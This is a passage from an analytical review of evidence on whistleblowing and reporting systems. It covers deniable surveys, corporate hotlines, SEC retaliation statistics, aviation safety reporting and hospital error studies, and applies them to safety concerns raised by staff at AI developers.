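Suppose the computer flips 20 percent of "no" answers to "yes", and 28 percent of the recorded answers are "yes". The true share is then (0.28 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.10. Among 100 employees, 10 said "yes" and 90 said "no", and the computer changed 18 of those 90. Of the 28 recorded "yes" answers, 10 are genuine, so any particular one has about a 36 percent chance of being genuine.

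This protection weakens as the problem becomes more common. If half the employees had said "yes", the computer would have recorded 60 "yes" answers per hundred employees, and 83 percent of those would be genuine, so an employee could much less plausibly deny having said "yes". If only 1 percent had said "yes", about 5 percent of the recorded "yes" answers would be genuine. Employees could then plausibly deny their answers, but an investigator who followed up a single "yes" would nearly always find nothing.

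Flipping also makes silence less attractive. An employee who is asked directly can be sure of a clean record if she says "no", but with a flip rate of 20 percent, her "no" has a one-in-five chance of being recorded as "yes".

In an older method, called randomised response, the employee adds the noise herself. She rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answers truthfully. Frightened people often say "no" whatever they roll. Each person who does this makes the remaining "yes" answers more incriminating, which gives others a reason to do the same, until the protection is gone. A computer flips answers regardless of how frightened employees are, but employees have to trust whoever runs it.

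### Harassment in two garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried deniable reporting at two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The company's senior managers had asked for help finding out how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers telephoned workers outside working hours and completed 2,245 surveys. They asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Some workers, chosen at random, answered directly. The others first heard that the system would record some "no" answers as "yes", which it did 20 percent of the time.

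Compared with asking directly, deniable reporting raised the share of workers who reported threats by 4.5 percentage points, physical harassment by 4.4 points and sexual harassment by 4.8 points. The rates for physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled because so few workers had reported either when asked directly. Workers who reported harassment when asked directly also said whether they had told the company, which shows how much its existing channels had missed.

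| Share of workers | Known to the company through its own channels | Reported when asked directly | Estimated from deniable reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.0% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.9% | 1.8% | 7.7% |

The first two columns come from slightly different groups of workers, so the first figure for sexual harassment is a little higher than the second. If the workers who spoke up only when they had deniability had not already told the company, its channels had picked up roughly a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment and about a sixth of the physical harassment.

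Some workers had a longer, friendlier conversation with the interviewer before the sensitive questions, and some did not have to name their team or supervisor. Neither change reliably increased reporting.

Boudreau and colleagues had no independent record of what supervisors had done, so they had to assume that nobody falsely claimed to have been harassed. That seems reasonable where such claims carry a stigma and bring no benefit, though the Hamburg game shows that the assumption can fail when a report saves someone's job. The interviewers' script also said that the system made it safe to report, and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have believed this without understanding the flipping. The method also depends on people following the procedure exactly. One interviewer did not, and the researchers had to discard 101 interviews.

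They also found that in 40 percent of teams at least one surveyed worker had experienced sexual harassment, but only 8 percent of those teams had two or more such workers. A company that waited for a second complaint before investigating would have missed most cases. The analysis covered only about seven workers per team, so it probably missed some second victims, but it still gives companies a strong reason not to dismiss a report just because nobody else has made one.

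A telephone survey cannot show what happens to workers after they speak up. Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being* describes a later trial that three of the same researchers ran with Amader Kotha, a helpline for Bangladeshi workers. The researchers randomly assigned whole factories rather than individuals and surveyed workers repeatedly over a year, so they could follow changes that take months to appear.

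### Hotlines nobody can reach

Employees who are willing to report misconduct may still find that their company's hotline doesn't work. To test this, Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 firms with four different inquiries about alleged misconduct (Soltes 2020, *Paper Versus Practice*). At one-fifth of the firms he ran into obstacles such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email, according to a passage that ProMarket quotes from an earlier version of the paper.

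A hotline can exist mainly to satisfy outsiders. In that earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes noted that the US Department of Justice had hired a specialist to help judge whether companies' compliance programmes worked, partly because some existed only on paper. Large collections of hotline records come from lines that somebody answers, so researchers cannot use them to find disconnected lines.

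Soltes's test avoids the main weakness of the laboratory studies because it tested real companies that did not know they were taking part. But a working phone line shows only that reports can reach the company. The four-fifths of firms without such obstacles may still have investigated badly or not at all, and an outsider reporting an invented case cannot see whether a company would change anything in response to a real one.

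### Paying reporters and punishing wrongdoers

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) tested in a laboratory whether financial rewards displace people's moral motives for reporting. The experiment varied whether reporters received money and whether they could expect other people's approval or disapproval. Money made people significantly more likely to report and did not substantially weaken their other motives. The prospect of being judged by others increased reporting in some conditions and reduced it in others.

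This is good evidence that money can bring in reports, but it doesn't show that those reports would be useful. As Mechtenberg and colleagues point out, the participants could not make false reports, employers could not retaliate, and no prosecutor had to decide whom to believe. In the Hamburg game, people lied when a report alone was enough to save their jobs, and mostly stopped when the violation had to be confirmed. Rewards would probably work the same way, so whether a company pays for any report or only for confirmed ones should matter a great deal.

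How an organisation punishes wrongdoers may also affect how well its channel works. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of internal channels in organisations that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which it describes as usual in practice. It concludes that channels may backfire under these conditions. One plausible reason is that people who see a colleague punished lightly after a report have less to fear than people who can only guess what would happen. If so, opening a channel without being ready to act on its reports could be worse than having no channel.

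### From students and garment workers to AI engineers

Soltes's finding applies most readily to AI developers, because a disconnected phone line is useless to any employee. The gap between prediction and behaviour probably applies too, so asking an AI company's staff whether they would report a skipped test will tend to give too high a figure. The size of the gap may differ, however, because the Amsterdam students had only minutes to decide and were alone, while an engineer has weeks to think and colleagues to consult. She could use the time to gather evidence or to talk herself out of reporting.

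Protection from dismissal may matter less to someone a competitor would hire within a month. She would also have less reason to invent a report than the unproductive employees in Hamburg did. But her employer can retaliate by moving her off the work she cares about, a risk no employee in the game faced. The effect of rewards is even harder to judge. A sum that changes a student's behaviour in a laboratory would probably mean little to someone with valuable company shares, and a sum large enough to interest her might also make recipients doubt her motives.

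The prosecutors' scepticism could be a more serious problem at an AI developer than in the game, where they could pay a fixed price to find out for certain whether a report was true. At a developer, the recipient of a warning that a test cannot detect a dangerous ability may have to spend weeks of specialists' time on it and still not know whether the warning was right. If protection makes recipients a little more doubtful, they will find it easiest to drop the concerns that take the most work to check.

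Deniable reporting gives imprecise estimates in small teams. Suppose three members of a 30-person team, or 10 percent, would say "yes", and the computer has a 20 percent chance of flipping each "no" to "yes". Random flipping alone gives the estimate a typical error of about 9 percentage points, so it could easily come out near zero or near 20 percent. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this error by fixing the number of flips in advance. With exactly six answers set to "yes" in the team of 30, the typical error falls to about 3 points. However, this gives reporters weaker cover, because a manager who knows the number and sees nine "yes" answers can be certain that at least three people answered "yes" themselves.

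Unlike the garment workers, engineers could inspect the code that flips answers, but they would also know that whoever controls the server could log the original answers. The method also works only for yes-or-no questions. An AI developer could use it to learn that about a tenth of a department had seen a launch go ahead without a required test, but to correct the problem it would need to know which launch and which test. Those details are harder to protect in the same way, because a computer cannot easily invent convincing false ones to hide them.

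## Large samples of hotline reports and whistleblower cases

Unlike laboratory experiments, real hotlines involve people who risk their careers by reporting and companies that risk being sued. But researchers cannot count the people who kept quiet, so they need another measure of trouble to compare with the number of reports. The largest study of hotline records used lawsuits and government fines.

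### Two million reports and the lawsuits that followed

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports to over 1,000 listed US firms. The records came from NAVEX, which runs phone and web hotlines for other organisations. For each report, they showed the kind of problem, how much information was given, how long management took to review it and the outcome. They did not include names or the text of the complaints.

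US law requires listed companies to have a procedure for complaints about accounting, as Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* explains. The study therefore compares firms whose channels receive many reports with firms whose channels receive few, and cannot show what happens at a firm with no channel.

Stubben and Welch measured in three ways how actively each firm's staff used its system, including by the number of reports. They then used regressions to estimate how later lawsuits varied with this activity, adjusting for other measured differences. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the professors' summary of an early draft, gives the size of the link.

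| For each one-standard-deviation rise in use | In the following year | Over the following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

A standard deviation measures how far firms typically are from the average. For a firm with 50 pending lawsuits, the first figure amounts to about two fewer lawsuits. A later version of the study, using data from the research group Good Jobs First, also linked more reports to fewer government fines.

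Firms with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which suggests that the number of reports depends more on how willing employees are to speak up than on how many problems a firm has. Stubben and Welch also argue that reports help managers deal with problems before they lead to lawsuits. That may well be right, but we could see the same pattern even if the reports changed nothing.

### Good hotlines or good firms

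Firms with busy hotlines tended to be older and more profitable than the others, and to have stronger corporate governance. Firms with quiet hotlines made more of the discretionary accounting adjustments that researchers treat as a sign of manipulated earnings. Welch told Financial Advisor that larger and more profitable firms have more resources to spend on governance.

Researchers can adjust a regression for a firm's age and profit, which they can measure, but not easily for a chief executive who answers complaints in person and refuses to cheat staff on overtime. Employees at that executive's firm would probably use the hotline more and sue less even if nobody read the reports.

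The order of events is only weak evidence of whether reporting affects lawsuits or the reverse. The study related reports to lawsuits pending in later years, but a lawsuit can stay pending for a long time, so some may have begun before the reports were made. A firm with many lawsuits might also tell its managers to keep complaints out of writing, in which case the lawsuits would have caused the low number of reports.

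Fewer lawsuits could also mean that firms contained problems rather than learned from them. Accounts differ on whether firms with heavily used internal reporting systems also had fewer reports to regulators. The 2018 summary found no evidence that these firms had more external reports, while Welch later wrote in Security Magazine that they had fewer. Even a clear drop would fit both explanations, because employees have little reason to call a regulator about a problem the firm has fixed and may be afraid to call about one it has hushed up.

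To separate these explanations, researchers could choose firms at random, promote the hotline at half of them, and compare lawsuits several years later.

According to Audit Analytics, the records also show that managers reviewed reports about accounting, retaliation or misconduct by management more often than complaints about human resources. But getting managers' attention doesn't guarantee a good response. In November 2016, employees at the medical company MiMedx told corporate officials about channel stuffing, an illegal way of booking revenue. The company denied it and sued two of the employees. An internal investigation later confirmed the misconduct, and the company had to correct its accounts.

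The most useful lesson for a company's directors is probably that a lack of reports should not reassure them. In an article that NAVEX republished, Stubben and Welch wrote that many executive teams had a stated "goal" of zero reports. A company can reach that goal by never telling its staff that the hotline exists. Of the five senses in which a channel can work, the study directly measures use. Its evidence on whether companies correct problems is indirect and comes from the absence of lawsuits.

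### What ordinary hotlines receive

NAVEX also publishes yearly figures from its customers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports from 2025 at 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. Unlike the lawsuit study, it has a figure relevant to each of the five senses, although some are poor measures.

| The channel works in that... | Figure for 2025 | Main difficulty |
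|---|---|---|
| people use it | Median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees | The median is 2.36 at organisations that also log emails and conversations, and 1.06 at those that log only phone and web reports |
| it detects real problems | The median organisation confirmed 44% of allegations | The employer decides, and the figure leaves out reports with too little information |
| the company corrects the problem | 13.7% of confirmed reports led to no action; the median case took 28 days to close | Some organisations close a case when they pass it to another department |
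| reporters come to no harm | 1.2% of reports alleged retaliation; employers confirmed 16% of such claims | People who fear retaliation may not report it to the same employer |
| practice changes | 7.1% of confirmed reports led to a policy review or change | A review that changes nothing still counts |

The last figure, which comes closest to measuring double-loop learning, has fallen from 9.7 percent in 2022. It was higher for reports about the environment, health and safety (12.1 percent) than for those about workplace conduct (5.5 percent), perhaps because organisations are more likely to blame a procedure for an unsafe machine than for a rude manager. However, NAVEX assigns each confirmed report only one outcome, so a case that led to both an employee's dismissal and a new rule might be recorded only as a dismissal.

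Employers confirmed only 16 percent of retaliation claims, compared with 45 percent of harassment claims and 32 percent of discrimination claims. Some people who report retaliation will be mistaken about why they lost a project or a promotion. But retaliation is also hard to prove, because a manager can usually give another reason for the decision, and the employer has a legal interest in accepting that reason. We can't tell from the figure how much each explanation contributes, so it would be wrong to conclude that five in six claims were false.

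At the median organisation, 55 percent of reports were anonymous. Employers confirmed about a third of anonymous reports and half of named ones. This gap does not show that anonymous reporters are less truthful, because investigators can ask them further questions only if they return to the system. At the median organisation, 31 percent of anonymous reports had such a follow-up, the highest rate in five years.

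NAVEX includes only organisations that received at least ten reports in the year, so few companies with little-used hotlines appear in these figures. At the median rate, a company needs about 600 employees to reach ten reports. A company with 300 employees needs at least 3.3 reports per 100 employees, twice the overall median. A small AI developer that used the rate for small organisations as a benchmark would therefore be comparing itself with companies that receive unusually many reports for their size.

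NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has a commercial reason to present a high volume of reports as a sign of health. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, does not have that interest, and it similarly found that companies with more mature whistleblowing practices generally had more disclosures per employee. It also found that 58 percent of companies had not asked employees in the past year for feedback on the whistleblowing programme or on speaking up.

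The benchmark has no separate figures for technology companies, though NAVEX sells breakdowns by industry. At least one frontier AI developer, Anthropic, takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI. AIWI's *AI Companies* compared six AI companies and found that none published the outcomes of the reports it received.

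A more basic obstacle to applying these records to AI is that few of the reports concern product safety. Nearly half of all reports in the benchmark concern workplace conduct. The category closest to a safety concern about a model is "product quality and safety", which includes claims that a product puts people at risk and makes up 0.69 percent of reports. At these rates, an AI developer with 2,000 employees would receive about 33 reports a year, and one about product quality or safety roughly every four years.

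The true number would probably be higher, because so many of the developer's staff work on a product they consider risky. But the comparison shows how little experience ordinary hotline teams have with such reports. It also means a developer could match the benchmark on every measure without having handled a single safety concern. Employers confirmed 69 percent of the product quality and safety reports they resolved, a far higher share than for most kinds of workplace conduct, so their rarity is no reason to take them lightly.

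### Thirty famous whistleblowers

A hotline record ends when the company closes the case, but the reporter may keep raising the concern. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) describe whistleblowing as a protracted process in which people often try several times before anyone acts. They found that whistleblowers tend to choose a more independent and external recipient at each step. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites this finding and describes the same pattern in famous cases.

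The researchers drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic sources to record 58 details, such as whom the person told first and how the employer responded.

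Fifteen of the 30 whistleblowers first reported internally. By their last report, at least 25 had gone to someone outside their organisation. Between 17 and 20 of the 30 (57 to 67 percent) faced retaliation; the figure is a range because the sources were unclear in some cases. Harassment and unjust dismissal were the most common forms, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half of the 30 but helped those of at least five.

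None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for whistleblowers in general. If 1,000 employees report a problem internally, their companies might resolve 900 of the cases well and without publicity, while the other 100 employees go to a regulator or a journalist. A list of famous whistleblowers will draw almost entirely on those 100, so nearly everyone on it will have gone outside the company, even though the internal channels worked nine times out of ten. Retaliation also makes a case more newsworthy, so it will be more common on the list than in ordinary workplaces.

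Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias and a related one, that their sample contains only people whose reports eventually succeeded. They argue that the sample can still be informative where its patterns match those of broader studies, as with the movement towards external recipients. That argument is reasonable for the direction of the movement, but it doesn't make the figure of 25 out of 30 reliable.

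The sample is unusual in that only four of the 30 sought anonymity, whereas more than half the reports to a typical NAVEX customer are anonymous. It also differs on retaliation. *The SEC Whistleblower Program Year in Review*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a US survey in which 21 percent of employees who had reported misconduct said they experienced some form of retaliation. That survey is limited because it relies on employees' own accounts and many of their reports were probably minor, but it does include people whose cases never reached the newspapers.

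The cases are better evidence of what whistleblowers worry about. Beri and Baker found fear of retaliation in at least 13 of them and doubt that anyone would act in at least 12. As far as the sources reveal, the two worries were about equally common. But everyone in the sample reported anyway, so the cases cannot show which worry keeps more people silent.

The cases also contain a rare hint about whether organisations learn. At least 20 of the 30 involved an organisation with an earlier whistleblower, and at least 16 involved one that later had another. This could mean that the organisations corrected individual errors but not their causes. It could equally reflect their size, because the median organisation had about 38,000 employees and would probably have had several whistleblowers even if it learned from each. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether the later whistleblowers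 reported the same fault.

### Is it more dangerous to report internally?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates financial markets and pays rewards to whistleblowers. AIWI writes that about 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblowers reported internally first, and that people who did so account for 95 percent of the retaliation cases "documented by the SEC". These figures seem to show that internal channels are dangerous, and an engineer who read them might reasonably decide to avoid her company's channel.

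The 75 percent figure comes from the SEC's annual report for 2021 and refers to people who received an award. JD Supra, a legal publisher, gives it as "more than 75%" and says that the share was higher in earlier years and that the SEC has since stopped publishing it. The law firm Outten & Golden says only that a majority of the insiders who received awards in 2024 had tried to report internally first.

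The 95 percent figure probably comes from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, rather than from the SEC. Lawyers and staff at a firm that represents whistleblowers compiled the data from published decisions in retaliation cases between 2010 and 2018. In the 102 cases where the record made clear how the person had reported, about 91 percent had reported only internally, 4 percent both internally and to the government, and 5 percent only to the government. In total, about 95 percent had therefore reported internally. In a smaller group of 19 cases in which a ruling found illegal retaliation, 18 people, also about 95 percent, had reported only internally.

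A hypothetical group of 1,000 whistleblowers shows how the two figures translate into risk. In this group, 750 reported internally first and 250 went straight outside. If 100 of them suffered retaliation, 95 from the internal group and 5 from the external one, the risk would be 12.7 percent (95 in 750) for the internal group and 2 percent (5 in 250) for the external one, which makes internal reporting look about six times as dangerous.

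That result depends on the assumption that 75 percent of all whistleblowers report internally first. If p is the share who do so, and q is their share of retaliation cases, then

relative risk = (q / p) ÷ ((1 − q) / (1 − p))

With q fixed at 95 percent, the answer changes greatly with p:

| Share of all whistleblowers who report internally first | Risk of reporting internally, relative to going straight outside |
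|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times |
| 90% | 2.1 times |
| 95% | the same |
| 98% | 0.4 times |

If 95 percent of all whistleblowers report internally first, they would suffer 95 percent of the retaliation even if reporting internally were no riskier than going outside first. If more than 95 percent report internally first and they still suffer 95 percent of the retaliation, internal reporting is the safer choice.

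The SEC's 75 percent is a poor estimate of that share because everyone who received an award eventually went to the SEC. Most of the people in the retaliation cases never went to the government. An accountant who told her manager about false invoices, lost her job and sued would count towards the 95 percent but could not count towards the 75 percent. The right starting figure would include everyone who reported this kind of wrongdoing to anyone, including the many whose managers dealt with it.

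Nobody seems to have counted that group. A crude estimate compares the roughly 54,000 accounting and auditing reports in NAVEX's 2025 data with the roughly 25,000 tips that the SEC received in its 2024 financial year, according to Beri and Baker. About 68 percent of the combined total were internal. But this leaves out concerns that employees raised with a manager who never logged them, and all internal reports at companies that don't use NAVEX. It also includes SEC tips from people who never worked for the company they reported. Correcting for these would raise the internal share, perhaps well above 95 percent, though some of the accounting reports would never have interested the SEC.

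The comparison is also fragile because its evidence on the safety of going straight to the government comes from only about five people, five percent of 102. If there had been ten, the sixfold risk would have fallen to about threefold. Court cases are a selective record of retaliation too, since they omit people who settled, could not afford a lawyer or put up with a quiet demotion.

Internal reporting could still be more dangerous than external reporting. Kohn and colleagues suggest that external whistleblowers suffer less retaliation partly because the law lets them report to the SEC anonymously, and an employer cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify. If much of the protection comes from anonymity, a company could offer some of that protection by accepting anonymous reports through its own channel. But neither route would hide the engineer who found the skipped safety test if only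 a few people could have known about it.

A company could measure this risk much more directly by comparing the share of whistleblowers who left after their report with the departure rate among similar employees who had not reported anything. AIWI wants AI companies to publish the first of these figures. The company would need several years of reports to get a reliable answer, and the comparison would still miss people who stayed but lost the work they cared about. However, it would not depend on a guess about how many whistleblowers there are.

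## Reporting systems in aviation, hospitals and nuclear regulation

Ordinary hotline teams rarely receive safety concerns, but reporting systems in aviation, hospitals and nuclear regulation have collected them for decades. Their records can show more about how organisations learn than hotline data, because some cover what an organisation was told before an accident and what it did with the information.

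### A near miss that one airline shared only with its own pilots

In October 1974 a controller cleared an airline crew to approach Dulles Airport, near Washington. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude he had seen on the approach chart. He had overlooked a higher minimum for the stretch they were crossing. The crew landed safely, looked at the chart again, and realised they had descended much too early.

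The pilots reported the mistake to their employer, which NASA's newsletter *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies as United. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (1975), the airline had started a programme that January in which pilots could report hazards without giving their names or risking punishment. The airline investigated, spoke to the control tower at Dulles, and asked several of its pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline decided it had nothing to recommend to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it sent its own crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude.

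Six weeks after the near miss, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach. The captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch and discussed it with his crew, but still concluded that they could descend to 1,800. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

United's channel worked in most of the ways that matter to a single company. The crew used it, their report was accurate, the airline did not punish them, and it warned its other pilots. But TWA's pilots flew the same approach and did not get the notice. United also trusted its test of the chart too much. Even if one pilot in ten would misread the chart, there would be a 59 percent chance that five pilots in a row would all read it correctly. Pilots also have more time to read a chart at a desk than when flying in cloud.

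NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) blames the crash on the lack of any system for passing such information between airlines. This is only part of the explanation, because the FAA had known for years that pilots and controllers understood these clearances differently. The US Air Force had questioned the procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA wrote to the FAA that the situation was potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem. That December it issued a notice cautioning its controllers, but it cancelled the notice the following June. A shared reporting system might have warned TWA's crew, but the FAA had still not resolved the problem TWA had reported.

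### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report

Witnesses told the crash investigators that people did not report hazards because they feared punishment. In spring 1975 the FAA announced a national reporting programme, and at first it planned to receive the reports itself. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA soon recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

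Anyone involved in aviation can send a report online or by post. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, without removing the names. All other reports stay confidential.

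Two analysts then read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are former pilots, controllers, mechanics and other specialists with at least ten years' experience each (NASA, 2021). They combine reports about the same event and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove every detail that could identify anyone and return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and destroys the original report. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

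If the analysts see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. They also discuss selected alerts with the FAA in a monthly call. NASA cannot order anyone to act, but it publishes many of the reports in a searchable database and excerpts in a monthly newsletter, so pilots at every airline can read about an ambiguous approach.

The FAA may not use a report sent to NASA to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the person sent NASA a report within ten days and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

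Conduct can fail to count as "inadvertent" even if it was not deliberate. The law firm Shackelford describes a pilot who lost the waiver for this reason.

The waiver encourages people to report their own mistakes, whereas a whistleblower usually reports somebody else's. At the AI company that skipped a safety test, it would not help the engineer who noticed, because she had done nothing wrong, or the launch manager, if he had chosen to skip the test. It would help a colleague who forgot to run the test and might otherwise be unlikely to report it.

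### Two million reports and an unknown number of prevented accidents

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days, 2,568 in March 1996 and, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), 11,992 in June 2026. The total has passed 2.3 million. NASA issued 35 alerts in June 2026, or one for every 343 reports. The ratio is low partly because many reports describe slips that need no alert, or events that someone else has also reported.

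Given Tamuz's warning about voluntary reporting, the growth in reports also does not mean that flying has become more dangerous. Reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The FAA considers the data much better for finding hazards to investigate than for measuring trends, partly because NASA does not verify most of the reports.

Some alerts clearly led to corrections. After one, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews could mistake for part of a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for a holding pattern and arranged to correct them. NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

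These examples show that reports can change practice before an accident happens, but not how many accidents ASRS has prevented. NASA calls that number "unknowable". Over the same fifty years, airlines also got better warning systems, engines and training, and no comparable country adopted the reporting system without such improvements. The case for ASRS therefore rests on the corrections traceable to particular reports, which I would give more weight than the totals.

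### Warnings before the Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators then searched every available system for earlier close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives the results.

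| Source | Close calls found | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 33 | 1988–2024 | 0.9 |
| Airline pilots' reports to company programmes | 85 | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 17.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 8.2 |
| Army near-miss reports | 0 | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | about 4,700 |
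| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | about 26 |

Pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight, and the wider category includes many encounters that would not have alarmed them, so the radar figures do not show that crews failed to report thousands of emergencies. But the Army's total of zero near-miss reports is hard to excuse. On the stretch of helicopter route that included the collision site, 260 of 523 flights over about a year went above the altitude limit at least once. About four-fifths of the helicopter flights on the area's routes were military. An Army safety officer who relied on near-miss reports would have seen no sign of a problem, and had no data from the helicopters' own instruments that could have revealed one.

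The reports that did arrive were good. They described helicopters above their permitted altitude, controllers doing two jobs at once, and conflicts near the runway that the airliner was approaching. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, an airline pilot told ASRS about a helicopter about 300 feet below his aircraft and asked for better separation on that approach.

The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to review the available data and to act on recommendations among the probable causes of the midair collision over the Potomac River. Local controllers and helicopter operators had proposed changes to the route, but the FAA did not adopt them, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation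 also feared retaliation for raising safety issues. They were afraid to speak to their own managers even though the FAA has funded a widely praised reporting system for half a century.

In 2025, as before the TWA crash, the FAA had received information but did not act on it in time. Much the same happened with the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, which Tamuz used to show how ASRS data can fail to reach the right decision makers. Judging ASRS only by such cases would be unfair, because when somebody fixes a hazard after an alert, there is no accident to investigate. But the cases do show that protecting reporters and analysing their reports well is not enough when nobody has to decide what to do about an alert.

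Practitioners think that this also affects whether people keep reporting. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) quotes safety consultant Antonio Cortés as saying that the belief that a report will lead to action often outweighs every other influence. One major airline requires managers to respond to every concern by the end of the shift, even if only to say that they have passed it to a committee. This is professional opinion rather than measurement, but it fits Morrison and Milliken's theory that people stop speaking up when they expect nothing to happen.

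Many airlines now also run their own programmes. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, the company, the FAA and usually a union agree to deal with reported problems through correction rather than discipline. This addresses pilots' fear of being disciplined by their employer, which ASRS cannot remove because NASA's promise does not bind employers. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 262 operators with 767 such programmes.

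### Better-led hospital units that recorded more errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a study of medication errors in hospitals. She expected nursing units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that, across eight units, investigators instead detected more errors where nurses rated their manager and unit more highly. The highest detected error rate was more than ten times the lowest.

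Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to reveal their errors. The investigators checked patients' charts but also relied on what staff told them, so a unit whose staff were afraid to report errors could look safe. To test her suspicion, she asked a second researcher to interview and observe the same units without knowing her results or hypothesis, as CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* describes. Nurses in the two units with the most recorded errors told him that mistakes were natural and that the drugs were too dangerous for anyone to hide a mistake. In a stricter unit, a nurse who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

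Edmondson called this difference psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors or disagree without being punished. It varied between units of the same hospital, which makes a company-wide average misleading. An AI developer could have a safety team that argues freely and a product team that says nothing, and the average from a company-wide survey would hide the difference.

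The study covered only eight units, and with a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 before researchers would normally rule out chance. The units also treated different patients. The second researcher's observations are the best support for Edmondson's explanation, because he did not know which units were supposed to be open. But his observations do not show how many errors each unit made, or whether the open units harmed fewer patients. Like the hotline data, the study is a strong reason not to treat a low number of reports as good news, but much weaker evidence that openness makes people safer.

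### Problems that nurses fixed themselves

Fear only partly explains why hospital staff stay silent. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003), which drew on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, distinguishes errors from problems. An error is a task that someone carries out wrongly or unnecessarily when existing information could have prevented the mistake. In one example, staff prepared a patient for a colonoscopy before a specialist reviewed the case and cancelled the procedure. A problem is something that stops a nurse from working as planned, such as missing medicine or broken equipment.

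Problems were far more common than errors. In more than nine cases out of ten, the nurse worked around the problem without telling anyone who could remove its cause, even though problems were much less embarrassing than errors and should have been easy to report. For example, a nurse whose unit runs out of clean linen can take some from the unit next door. Her patient gets a clean bed, but the other unit runs short and the laundry staff never learn that they sent too little.

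Hospitals encouraged these quick repairs. They valued nurses who coped without help, gave them no spare time to look for the cause, and often had no manager nearby to tell. A nurse could also reasonably feel that she had done her job well. Tucker and Edmondson called such repairs first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving would also have dealt with the cause, or at least alerted someone who could.

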